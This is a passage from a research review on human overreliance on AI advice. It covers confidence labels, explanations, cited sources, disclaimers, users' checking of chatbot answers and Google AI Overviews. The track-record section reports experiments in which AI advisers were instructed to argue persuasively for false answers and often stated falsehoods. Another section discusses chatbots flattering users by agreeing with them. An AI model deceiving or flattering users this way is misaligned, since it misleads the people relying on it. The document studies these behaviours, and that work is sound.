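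Reversed labels led to both kinds of mistake. To measure the first, Fregosi and colleagues calculated the ratio of wrong to right final answers among people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. The ratio was 0.14 with suitable labels and 0.46 with reversed ones, so most people kept their right answer even when the wrong advice came with high confidence.

The opposite mistake, ignoring right advice, was more common. Among people who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, the corresponding score for failing to use it rose from 0.54 to 6.29. Most of them accepted the advice when it was labeled "highly confident" and ignored it when it was labeled "slightly confident". People in this experiment lost more by ignoring good advice that came with too little confidence, although discussions of AI confidence tend to focus on overconfident systems.

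The researchers suggest that participants sensed when the labels were wrong, since they rated advice with suitable labels as slightly more useful (2.21 on a four-point scale, against 2.09). The other results have a simpler explanation, which is that people took the labels at face value. They followed high-confidence advice and resisted low-confidence advice, and this helped or hurt them depending on which way the label pointed. Over the whole experiment, the high and low labels pointed the right way in only eight cases out of 15. A participant who had realised this would have ignored them. (The suitable and reversed labels also went with different puzzles, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the puzzles were.)

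The labels that Fregosi and colleagues call "well-calibrated" also separated right advice from wrong advice perfectly, which no real system does. In the published measurements that Yona and colleagues collected, models' confidence mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones on factual questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Labels based on such confidence estimates would probably bring only part of the 20-point gain.

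Fregosi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that people sometimes make better decisions when an AI system appears more confident than it is, because people are poor at interpreting probabilities. This is compatible with the result for reversed labels, although it seems to point the other way. Exaggeration can preserve the order of the answers, so that those that look most confident are still the most likely to be right, whereas reversed labels reverse that order. The experiments also presented confidence differently. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people disagree about what numbers mean, and 75% confidence has counted as high in one study and medium in another. Their results may not carry over to percentages.

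### Explanations and sources

Explanations and links to sources affect people's reliance on an answer differently. In the 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two choices and an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in four formats. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the summer of 2024.

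| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers, which were equally common.)

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible. The useful comparisons are therefore between answer formats.

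Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the system is right. If the rates in the table held for a system that was right 80% of the time, people would answer 58% of questions correctly with the answer alone, 65% with sources, 66% with an explanation and 69% with both. Explanations would increase overreliance but still leave people better informed on average. They would be a bad choice where accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

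Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations did, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for those who had none. The gap may overstate the effect of opening a source, because people who do so may be more careful to begin with. Even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

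If clickers and non-clickers would have overrelied equally without sources, then on these figures a little over half of the fall in overreliance came from the quarter of cases in which someone clicked. Some of the rest may come from people who read the links' titles without clicking. One participant in the earlier medical experiment by Kim and colleagues said that if a link's title matched the AI system's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

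#### Links that add credibility without support

Links can also make an answer look better without supporting it. In the 2025 experiment, people used a seven-point scale to rate how well each answer was justified. Adding sources to a wrong answer raised its average rating from 2.8 to 3.9, even though the sources were mostly accurate and so should often have counted against it. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

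*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which some answers had random, irrelevant citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, random or not, 42% checked at least one, and people who checked more often reported less trust. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance), though this comparison includes only 193 checked questions. Checking may reduce trust, but people may also check the answers they already doubt.

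Sources can therefore raise people's opinion of wrong answers and still make people less likely to accept them. A row of links makes both right and wrong answers look more credible, but a reader who opens a link may find information that contradicts the answer. The overall effect depends on how many people open the links and what they find. In Kim and colleagues' study, the sources were real and relevant, and enough people used them to reduce overreliance. If a product's links were irrelevant or invented and its users never opened them, the links would still make its answers look more credible, with nothing to offset that effect.

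#### Answers that contradict themselves

In the 2025 experiment, people accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One of the three stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

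Contradictions in an answer are a useful warning because they are associated with errors and readers can see them without checking another source. But the finding rests on three questions, and the contradictions arose by accident, so something else about those questions may explain it. Contradictions could also become rarer as models improve. There would then be fewer errors of this kind, but the remaining errors would be more coherent and harder to notice.

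### Agreement and flattery

A chatbot can also win trust by agreeing with the user, but disagreement is often what makes people recheck their answers. In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, participants who chose one answer and then saw the AI system recommend another had to ask which was wrong. If the system had repeated their first answer, nothing would have prompted that question, and the system would have seemed right even to participants who were wrong.

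The usual measures of reliance are badly suited to chatbots that tend to agree with their users. Many researchers count only the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI system's, because the person visibly chooses between the two only in those cases. A chatbot that always endorsed the user's view would produce no such cases, so this measure would show no overreliance even though the chatbot left every one of the user's mistakes uncorrected.

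Politeness, warmth and flattery are different things. A chatbot can politely tell a user that she is wrong, for example. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and advice. One varied the chatbot's politeness, but none varied how readily it agreed with the user. To test how flattery affects reliance, researchers would need to record people's views, have the chatbot agree or disagree with them regardless of who is right, and then see whether people correct their own errors.

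### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance by adding something to the answer or leaving something out. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such methods in an experiment with 400 people. The first added a disclaimer asking people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. The second highlighted in red the words to which the model had assigned low probabilities. The third gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer, so people had to work it out. A control group saw ordinary advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

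Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, first alone and then with advice. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column divides the first rate by the second, so a person who accepts helpful and harmful advice equally often scores 1.

| Advice on logic questions | Helpful advice accepted | Harmful advice accepted | Ratio |
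|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Overreliance was lower with all three methods, although the drop was only borderline significant for the disclaimer. Highlighting and unstated answers also seemed to make people reject more of the helpful advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. None of the methods significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if everyone had always picked the better of the two answers.

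In a second task, participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs. Because people can follow this kind of advice partway, Bo and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their first guess toward the advice. Someone who guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway. With ordinary advice, people moved more than halfway 80% of the time when the advice was helpful and 61% of the time when it was harmful. When the advice left out its final figure, both rates were 45%, so these participants relied on the AI system less and were no more likely to follow helpful advice than harmful advice.

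No method significantly improved the ratio on the jar task under any of the three cut-offs the researchers used to define reliance. This casts some doubt on the disclaimer's success with the logic questions, which was the only positive result in 12 comparisons of the ratio and had a p-value of 0.04. Bo and colleagues tested each of the three methods on one logic measure and three jar measures, and did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 12 comparisons would produce 0.6 false positives on average if none of the methods worked.

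Other evidence on disclaimers is also discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They report better results from telling people where a system tends to fail, which helped users spot errors in three areas. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a disclaimer that works at first may stop working once people have seen it a hundred times.

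Highlighting marked words the model might easily have replaced with others, which are not always the words most likely to be false. A model may assign similar probabilities to "roughly" and "about" when either would be correct, but a high probability to a false date. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and it gave them less confidence.

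Feeling certain didn't keep participants from misjudging the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow it than after they made the right one.

### What a cue has to do

A cue helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with one than with the other. To find the odds that an answer is right after seeing the cue, multiply the odds beforehand by the rate at which the cue appears with right answers, divided by its rate with wrong ones. If every answer carries a disclaimer, the two rates are equal and the odds don't change. Extra length and a confident tone don't help either if the model uses them regardless of accuracy.

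Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and hedges on 16 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Its hedging scores 0.70 on the scale that Yona and colleagues used, at the lower end of what they found for real models. The system hedges three times as often when it is wrong (60%) as when it is right (20%). The odds that an answer is right are therefore 4 to 3 with a hedge and 8 to 1 without one, compared with 4 to 1 overall.

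In this example, a reader who rejected all 28 hedged answers would discard 16 right ones to avoid 12 wrong ones. That makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does at least a third more harm than rejecting a right one. A system that stays silent when in doubt also withholds right answers. Yona and colleagues give an example in which a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by withholding more than half of its right answers.

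A cue can also help by prompting people to find information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. This probably explains why random hedges worked in the medical experiment, where people could search the internet, and why sources helped some people even though both right and wrong answers had links. It may also explain why the disclaimer seemed to help with logic questions, which people can think through again, but not with jars of beans, where looking again adds little information.

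For this purpose, a cue that differs between right and wrong answers is still better than one that doesn't, because people can use it to choose which answers to check. In the example, checking the 28 hedged answers would find 12 of the 20 errors, while checking 28 answers at random would find five or six.

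## Whether people check answers and learn from errors

Checking takes time and many AI answers are right, so a sensible person won't check every one. Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the loss a check would avoid, exceeds the effort of checking. For example, if acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour and checking takes three minutes, checking is worthwhile when the answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

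That threshold applies only if checking exposes every error. If it exposes only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 10%. People therefore have less reason to check claims that are hard to verify, even though these may be the ones they most need help with.

When errors are rare, checking an answer can take more time than it saves. Suppose a check takes three minutes and a wrong answer loses the user an hour. If 2% of answers are wrong, a check saves 1.2 minutes on average, so skipping it is reasonable, even though the user will occasionally lose an hour. Fluent answers also lead people to skip checks, because they make errors seem rarer than they are. If 10% of answers are wrong, a check saves six minutes on average, but a user who has just read a confident, well-organised reply may put the risk at 2% and skip it. The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one harmed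 by a mistake, as when an employee passes a wrong figure to a client.

This calculation leaves out what users learn about the system by checking, which helps them judge its later answers. If the 2% estimate is wrong, someone who never checks may never find out.

Biswas and Lin point out that psychologists have long described the search for evidence as a choice that people weigh against time and effort. Chatbot users face this choice constantly. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. Nobody could check all of those claims, so it matters whether people check the right ones.

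### Checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin's study gives a rough idea of how often people question a chatbot within the chat. It covers 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations in two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share publicly, and Biswas and Lin used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them collected.

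A language model read each answer, the reply to it and some of the earlier conversation, then gave the reply one of four labels. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" "Challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. "Accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. The fourth label covered replies that did not address any checkable claim, such as a change of subject.

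Excluding that last group leaves 368,644 qualifying replies. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them and carried on in the rest. Checking or challenging was more common in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%). People may be more inclined to share a conversation in which the chatbot said something odd, which would raise the ShareChat figure, but the two collections also differ in their users and models.

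The model's labels are imperfect. One person labelled 650 of the cases without seeing the model's choices and agreed with 92% of its "challenging" labels, 89% of its "checking" labels and 81% of its "accepting" labels. If every mistaken "accepting" label should have been "checking" or "challenging", the true share of checks and challenges combined would be around 40% rather than 28.7%. It is probably lower than 40%, since some of those replies may not have engaged with a claim. No second person labelled the same cases, so it is unclear how well two people would agree when distinguishing checking from challenging.

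A bigger problem is that the logs don't record private checking, so some people counted as "accepting" an answer had confirmed it elsewhere. The study also excludes every answer that received no reply, so it omits people who read one answer and left, whether to act on it or to check it.

The 28.7% figure may understate verification, but it may also overstate it, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same system that may have made the mistake. It is also unclear from the logs which answers were wrong. A rate of 28.7% could be more than enough if users mainly questioned wrong answers, but they would miss most errors if they chose answers at random.

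#### Claims of authority without a link

Many answers in the same logs seem to make checking harder than it needs to be. Of the answers that drew a qualifying reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were not much more likely than others to include an address, so a user who wants to check what "studies show" usually has to find the studies first.

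Both percentages need some correction. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to authority by searching for set phrases. A person reviewed about 20 of the matches and found that only 67% were real appeals. At that rate, about 21% of answers appeal to authority, which is 16 for every answer with a web address, rather than 24.

The figure for web addresses covers only the saved text, not what people saw on screen. Perplexity is built around sources, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contain written addresses, which suggests that the saved text omits many of the links users could click. Perplexity's files have fields for sources, but those from ChatGPT and Gemini do not. It is therefore safer to conclude that chatbots often appeal to authorities without naming a source in the text than that they almost never offer a link.

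#### Where the questioning happens

The wording of an answer poorly predicted whether the user would question it. Users checked hedged answers slightly more than others. When Biswas and Lin predicted the user's next move from features of the answer, they scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions from the conversation's topic, purpose and stage scored 0.59.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users in the tenth with the most questioning checked or challenged answers more than 70% of the time. These conversations made up 14% of those about technical help and 12% of those seeking information, but only 5% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users can spot an error without extra effort when code won't run, whereas flaws in a paragraph are less obvious.

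Users' scepticism also seemed to depend more on the conversation as a whole than on any one answer. After checking an answer, users checked the next one 22% of the time, compared with 8% after accepting one. Most of that gap remained when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, because some conversations contain a lot of checking throughout. Checking one answer adds only a little to the chance of checking the next.

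### A chatbot with web search beside it

A browser can record checking that doesn't appear in chat logs. Yazan and colleagues had 199 participants install an extension that listed the pages they opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened Google's results in a new tab. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

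Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the participants, 82 opened a non-AI web page for all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, although weighing the effort of checking against the harm from errors would favor checking wrong answers more often. Checking every answer wastes effort when the chatbot is right, and people who check nothing miss its errors.

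People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so catching the chatbot in an error might have lowered the trust a participant reported. People also looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. This feeling was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, because it made them more likely to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

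Participants still relied on the chatbot even with a search engine one click away. Their odds of getting a question right were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Web search may have reduced overreliance without eliminating it, but the experiment had no group without search for comparison.

People who opened more ordinary web pages weren't more accurate, but those who consulted another AI tool were. The questions explain much of this result, so it isn't a strong case against checking with a search engine. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they picked the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which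 is a genus, not a single animal. A hurried search could easily confirm that mistake. These questions made ordinary searches unusually weak at exposing errors. People also chose which sources to open, so the comparison can't establish that consulting another AI tool caused the higher accuracy.

#### The warm chatbot

Half the participants saw a neutral chatbot and the others saw a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, with the same facts and links.

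A warm tone from the chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer, but had no clear effect on how often people checked answers. Yazan and colleagues present this as evidence that warmth increases overreliance. However, the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and just missed the usual threshold for significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with any answer, which would also reduce underreliance. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm group did not get significantly fewer questions right, perhaps because participants who rejected its answer often chose another wrong one. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a friendly tone can increase agreement, but weaker evidence that it leaves people worse informed.

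#### Doubting an answer and using it anyway

People who doubt an answer don't always check it in a useful way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a chatbot on a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*). The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and counted how many ended up in the finished work.

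People who let through few errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. Those who let through many skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the statement anyway. A researcher reading the conversation logs would probably have counted that question as a check.

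These are correlations, and the researchers chose a time limit so that participants would need the chatbot's help. With more time, the same people might check its answers more carefully.

### Learning from an adviser's record

A person who doesn't check each answer could still learn over time which systems deserve trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varying how often an AI adviser was right and whether people found out.

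Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers after each discussion. They were not allowed to use other sources. The adviser was told to argue for one of the two options as persuasively as possible and was allowed to say false things.

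The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It supported the participant's original answer twice and opposed it twice, so participants could not judge its accuracy by whether it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its side.

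| Fifth conversation: share who adopted the adviser's answer | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, with feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
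| Experiment 3: one-line hint, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| Experiment 4: AI, with feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: human, with feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The fifth question differed between experiments, so not all rows can be compared across them. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was one participants felt very unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser's final argument was always false. Experiment 4 used questions that people answered confidently but got wrong half the time.

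#### With feedback and without

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Even so, 61% followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times, compared with 95% for one that had been right all four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were so unsure of their original answers.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback, and the adviser's track record no longer made a difference. An adviser that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded 89% of its group, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

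The two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues ran both versions together in Experiment 3 and randomly assigned 420 students to groups. With feedback, 67% switched from a correct answer to the adviser's false one when the adviser had always been right before, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 38% and the always-wrong one 48%. That last difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers, but there is no sign that they recognised one without feedback.

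All the advice at this stage of Experiment 3 was false, so these percentages are rates of overreliance. They also show a drawback of feedback that gets little attention in the paper. Among people whose adviser had always been right, 67% accepted its false answer if they had received feedback, but only 38% if they hadn't. Each group had between 39 and 61 people, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Learning that a system is reliable makes its occasional error more persuasive, so people who sensibly rely on an accurate system will sometimes accept its errors.

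One of the paper's main conclusions is that trust in AI systems starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. This fits the first two experiments, where reliance started high and had little room to rise. It fits less well where people began with a confident answer of their own. In Experiment 4, the planned test found no significant rise in reliance on an adviser that kept being right. But in a later exploratory comparison, which matched how often the advice was true, the share persuaded rose from 74% before the AI adviser had a record to 90% after four correct conversations. The rise was only borderline in another version of the analysis. A good record can probably increase reliance on an AI adviser when people have strong views of their own.

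#### Noticing errors without learning from them

People without feedback resisted many of the AI adviser's false claims in Experiment 3. When it disagreed with them in the early conversations, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They still went on to rely on it as much as other people relied on an adviser that had been right.

Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This makes sense if people treat each disagreement as unresolved. They can keep an answer just because they believe it is more likely to be right than the alternative, but they need some confidence about who was right before they permanently lower their trust in the adviser.

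Participants' ability to resist false arguments also depended on how confident they were in their original answer. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that true arguments from an AI system had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones among people who were 90% confident, and about one point among people who were 50% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which is where they are least protected against false answers. Confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

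People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

People's ratings of the advisers didn't always match their behavior. Students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just followed its advice. In Experiment 2, without feedback, students correctly reported that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they relied on all the advisers equally. A survey would have detected some awareness of the errors that didn't show in their decisions.

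They also had trouble explaining the errors. The always-wrong adviser had been instructed to mislead people, but even with feedback, they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes. The distinction matters because people can work around an adviser that is weak at physics by asking it about something else, but that won't help if it has been instructed to mislead them.

#### Hints and human advisers

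Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a line naming one answer as correct. These hints persuaded 17% of students on the final question, while conversations persuaded 42%. But feedback had a similar effect on both. Students who received feedback followed hints from a reliable source more than hints from an unreliable one (25% against 6%), while students without feedback followed the two at similar rates (19% against 16%).

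The simplest explanation is that people learned whether to follow a signal, as they might learn whether to trust a fuel gauge, without needing rapport or a record of good arguments. Conversation made the AI adviser more persuasive overall, whether or not its advice was good.

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. Adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, or a fellow participant, and all of them received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start, so they overstate how often either adviser changed someone's mind.

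The human advisers were not experts. They had answered the same hard questions themselves, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their original answer. The AI system's messages were about four times as long. When defending a correct answer, the humans said something false in 35% of conversations and the AI system in about 5%. One human, arguing for a true claim, wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The 83% and 65% are best read as comparing a well-informed, wordy adviser with an amateur one, not as evidence that people would choose a chatbot over a doctor or an engineer.

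A good record hardly helped human advisers. They persuaded 51% of people after four correct conversations and 45% after being right only half the time, a difference well within chance. For AI advisers, the figures were 90% and 55%. The humans' poor explanations may also be why their record mattered so little, since a person who learns that their adviser was right but remembers a muddled argument may put the success down to luck.

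#### How far the results carry

Experiment 4 gave everyone feedback, so the evidence about learning without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university. The students had no financial reason to be accurate, and they had all five conversations in a single session. In Experiment 1, the conversations averaged little more than a minute. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has far more chances to notice a pattern.

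The questions were also very hard. Students got 49% of them right before any advice, about what they would have scored by guessing. People who know so little about a subject can't easily tell a good adviser from a bad one, especially when the adviser picks the wrong one of two plausible options. On a more familiar subject, they would notice an absurd answer, such as a date of 1450 for the US constitution, and trust the adviser less. Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events and did learn to discount poor advisers without feedback.

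The design removed another clue that people use in daily life. When a person is usually right, an adviser who often agrees with them is probably good. In these experiments, people were wrong on half the chosen questions and the adviser agreed with them half the time, so they could not use agreement to judge the adviser. This made the test better controlled but harder than normal use.

Ordinary chatbots, unlike the AI advisers in these experiments, aren't instructed to defend false answers, and few people use a system that is wrong every time. The advisers made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they had to argue for the wrong side, compared with 7% when they argued for the right one. An accidental error might come with a weaker argument that is easier to see through, or it might occur on a topic where the model is unreliable and the reader doesn't know the right answer.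 The experiments can't show which is more common.

These limits affect the size of the numbers more than the main contrast. The track record made a detectable difference only with feedback, both across the first two experiments and in the randomised comparison. The always-wrong adviser is useful because it is an extreme case. If students couldn't recognise a system that was wrong four times out of four, they would have been very unlikely to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

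### Why unseen errors leave trust where it was

Feedback matters a lot, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a user trusts a chatbot as much as if they had seen it give 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so they expect 80% of its answers to be right. The chatbot then makes four errors in a row.

| What the user does with the four errors | Right | Wrong | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion beforehand | 8 | 2 | 80% |
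| Learns of all four | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Learns of none and draws no conclusion | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Learns of none and assumes they were right | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Checks one and assumes the other three were right | 11 | 3 | 79% |

(Expected accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the total. Statisticians know this as updating a beta distribution.)

A user who learns of the errors lowers the estimate to 57%. A user who doesn't notice them keeps it at 80%, because using the chatbot four more times has provided no new evidence about its accuracy. The fourth row shows a worse case, in which trust rises while the chatbot is failing because an answer that reads well and causes no immediate trouble is easy to count as a success.

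In the last row, the user checked one of four answers and found an error, but the estimate barely moved because the user counted the unchecked answers as right. Counting only the checked answer would give an estimate of 73% (8 right and 3 wrong). Occasional checks can keep trust close to accuracy if people treat unchecked answers as unknown. They also need to avoid favouring answers they already doubt when choosing which to check, because that would make the system look worse than it is.

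Long experience slows this kind of learning. If the user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy were based on 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, noticing four more errors would lower it only from 80% to 77%. Such a small change is reasonable if the chatbot and the type of question stay the same, but not if the user has moved from spelling to tax law, where the earlier answers are weak evidence of accuracy.

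The user's estimate of accuracy then affects whether they check. Suppose that a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes and a check takes six. At 80% expected accuracy, a check seems to save only four minutes on average, less than it takes, so the user skips it. At 57%, it seems to save almost nine, so the user checks. A user who learns of the four errors therefore starts checking and will catch more of the next ones, while a user who misses them keeps skipping checks and has little chance of finding out that anything is wrong.

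Users sometimes find out that an answer was wrong without checking it, as when a program crashes or a train turns out not to exist. For much of what people ask, feedback comes late, is mixed with other causes, or never comes. A rejected job application, for example, doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice on the covering letter was bad. In those cases, users can learn how much to trust the system by checking its answers against a separate source. A check that takes six minutes and saves only four on the current question can still be worth making if the user plans to ask fifty more like it, because it also helps them judge the later answers.

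## AI answers that search engines show unasked

An AI Overview is a summary that Google adds to a page of search results, usually above the links, whether or not the searcher wants one. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people saw these summaries. No person checks a summary before the searcher reads it.

### How an overview comes about

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, set out the steps Google has publicly described for producing an overview. Google's systems first decide whether a query should get one. The company says it shows an overview when AI adds something that ordinary results lack and when it has high confidence in the answer's quality. It holds overviews back on subjects that are sensitive, dangerous or changing quickly, but it doesn't publish the exact criteria. The systems then pick web pages on the subject, and a version of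 Gemini, Google's language model, writes a summary from them and links to them. Google's main claim about quality is that overviews generally don't hallucinate as other language-model products might, because the model works from real pages and not from memory alone.

Xu and colleagues used a program to enter 55,393 trending searches into Google from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI overview appeared for 13.7% of them, including 64.7% of queries that began with a question word and 9.5% of the rest. Questions starting with "how" triggered an overview 84% of the time, and those starting with "who" 48%. The rate was 7.5% for political queries, about half the average, and 26.6% for health queries, about twice the average, so Google doesn't limit overviews equally on all sensitive subjects.

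The 13.7% figure covers only trending searches, which follow the day's news, and half of these were about sport. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the everyday searches of several hundred Americans in early 2026 and found that 42% triggered an overview. More than 80% of those overviews were at the top of the page.

### The pages behind the summary

An overview typically cites eight web pages. Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using a score that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. The cited websites averaged 0.73, and those in the ordinary results on the same search pages averaged 0.61. Much of the gap probably comes from social media and other platforms with little editorial control, which made up half of the ordinary links but 14% of the cited ones.

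This advantage disappears when the comparison is limited to the top results. The first ordinary result scored slightly higher than the overviews (0.78 against 0.74), and the top three also scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. People mostly click on the top results, and Agarwal and Sen found that when an overview appeared, the lost clicks were mainly on the first three links. Overviews therefore mostly replace visits to websites about as credible as the ones they cite, rather than to the less credible ones further down.

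The scores also apply to whole websites, not individual pages, and 40% of the cited links had no score. On another measure of credibility, based on links between news sites, the overviews had no clear advantage.

Google describes overviews as backed by top web results, but 30% of the websites they cited did not appear on the first page of results. These websites scored slightly higher than the other cited ones, so Google does not appear to fill gaps with poor material. Still, someone who distrusts an overview and scrolls down the first page to check its sources won't find those websites there.

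### Unsupported claims and false claims

An overview can cite good sources and still summarize them inaccurately. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and had a language model compare each one with the text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clear support for the claim | 84.6% |
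| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% |

Before rounding, the last three rows add up to the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. They found at least one such claim in 58% of the overviews they could check.

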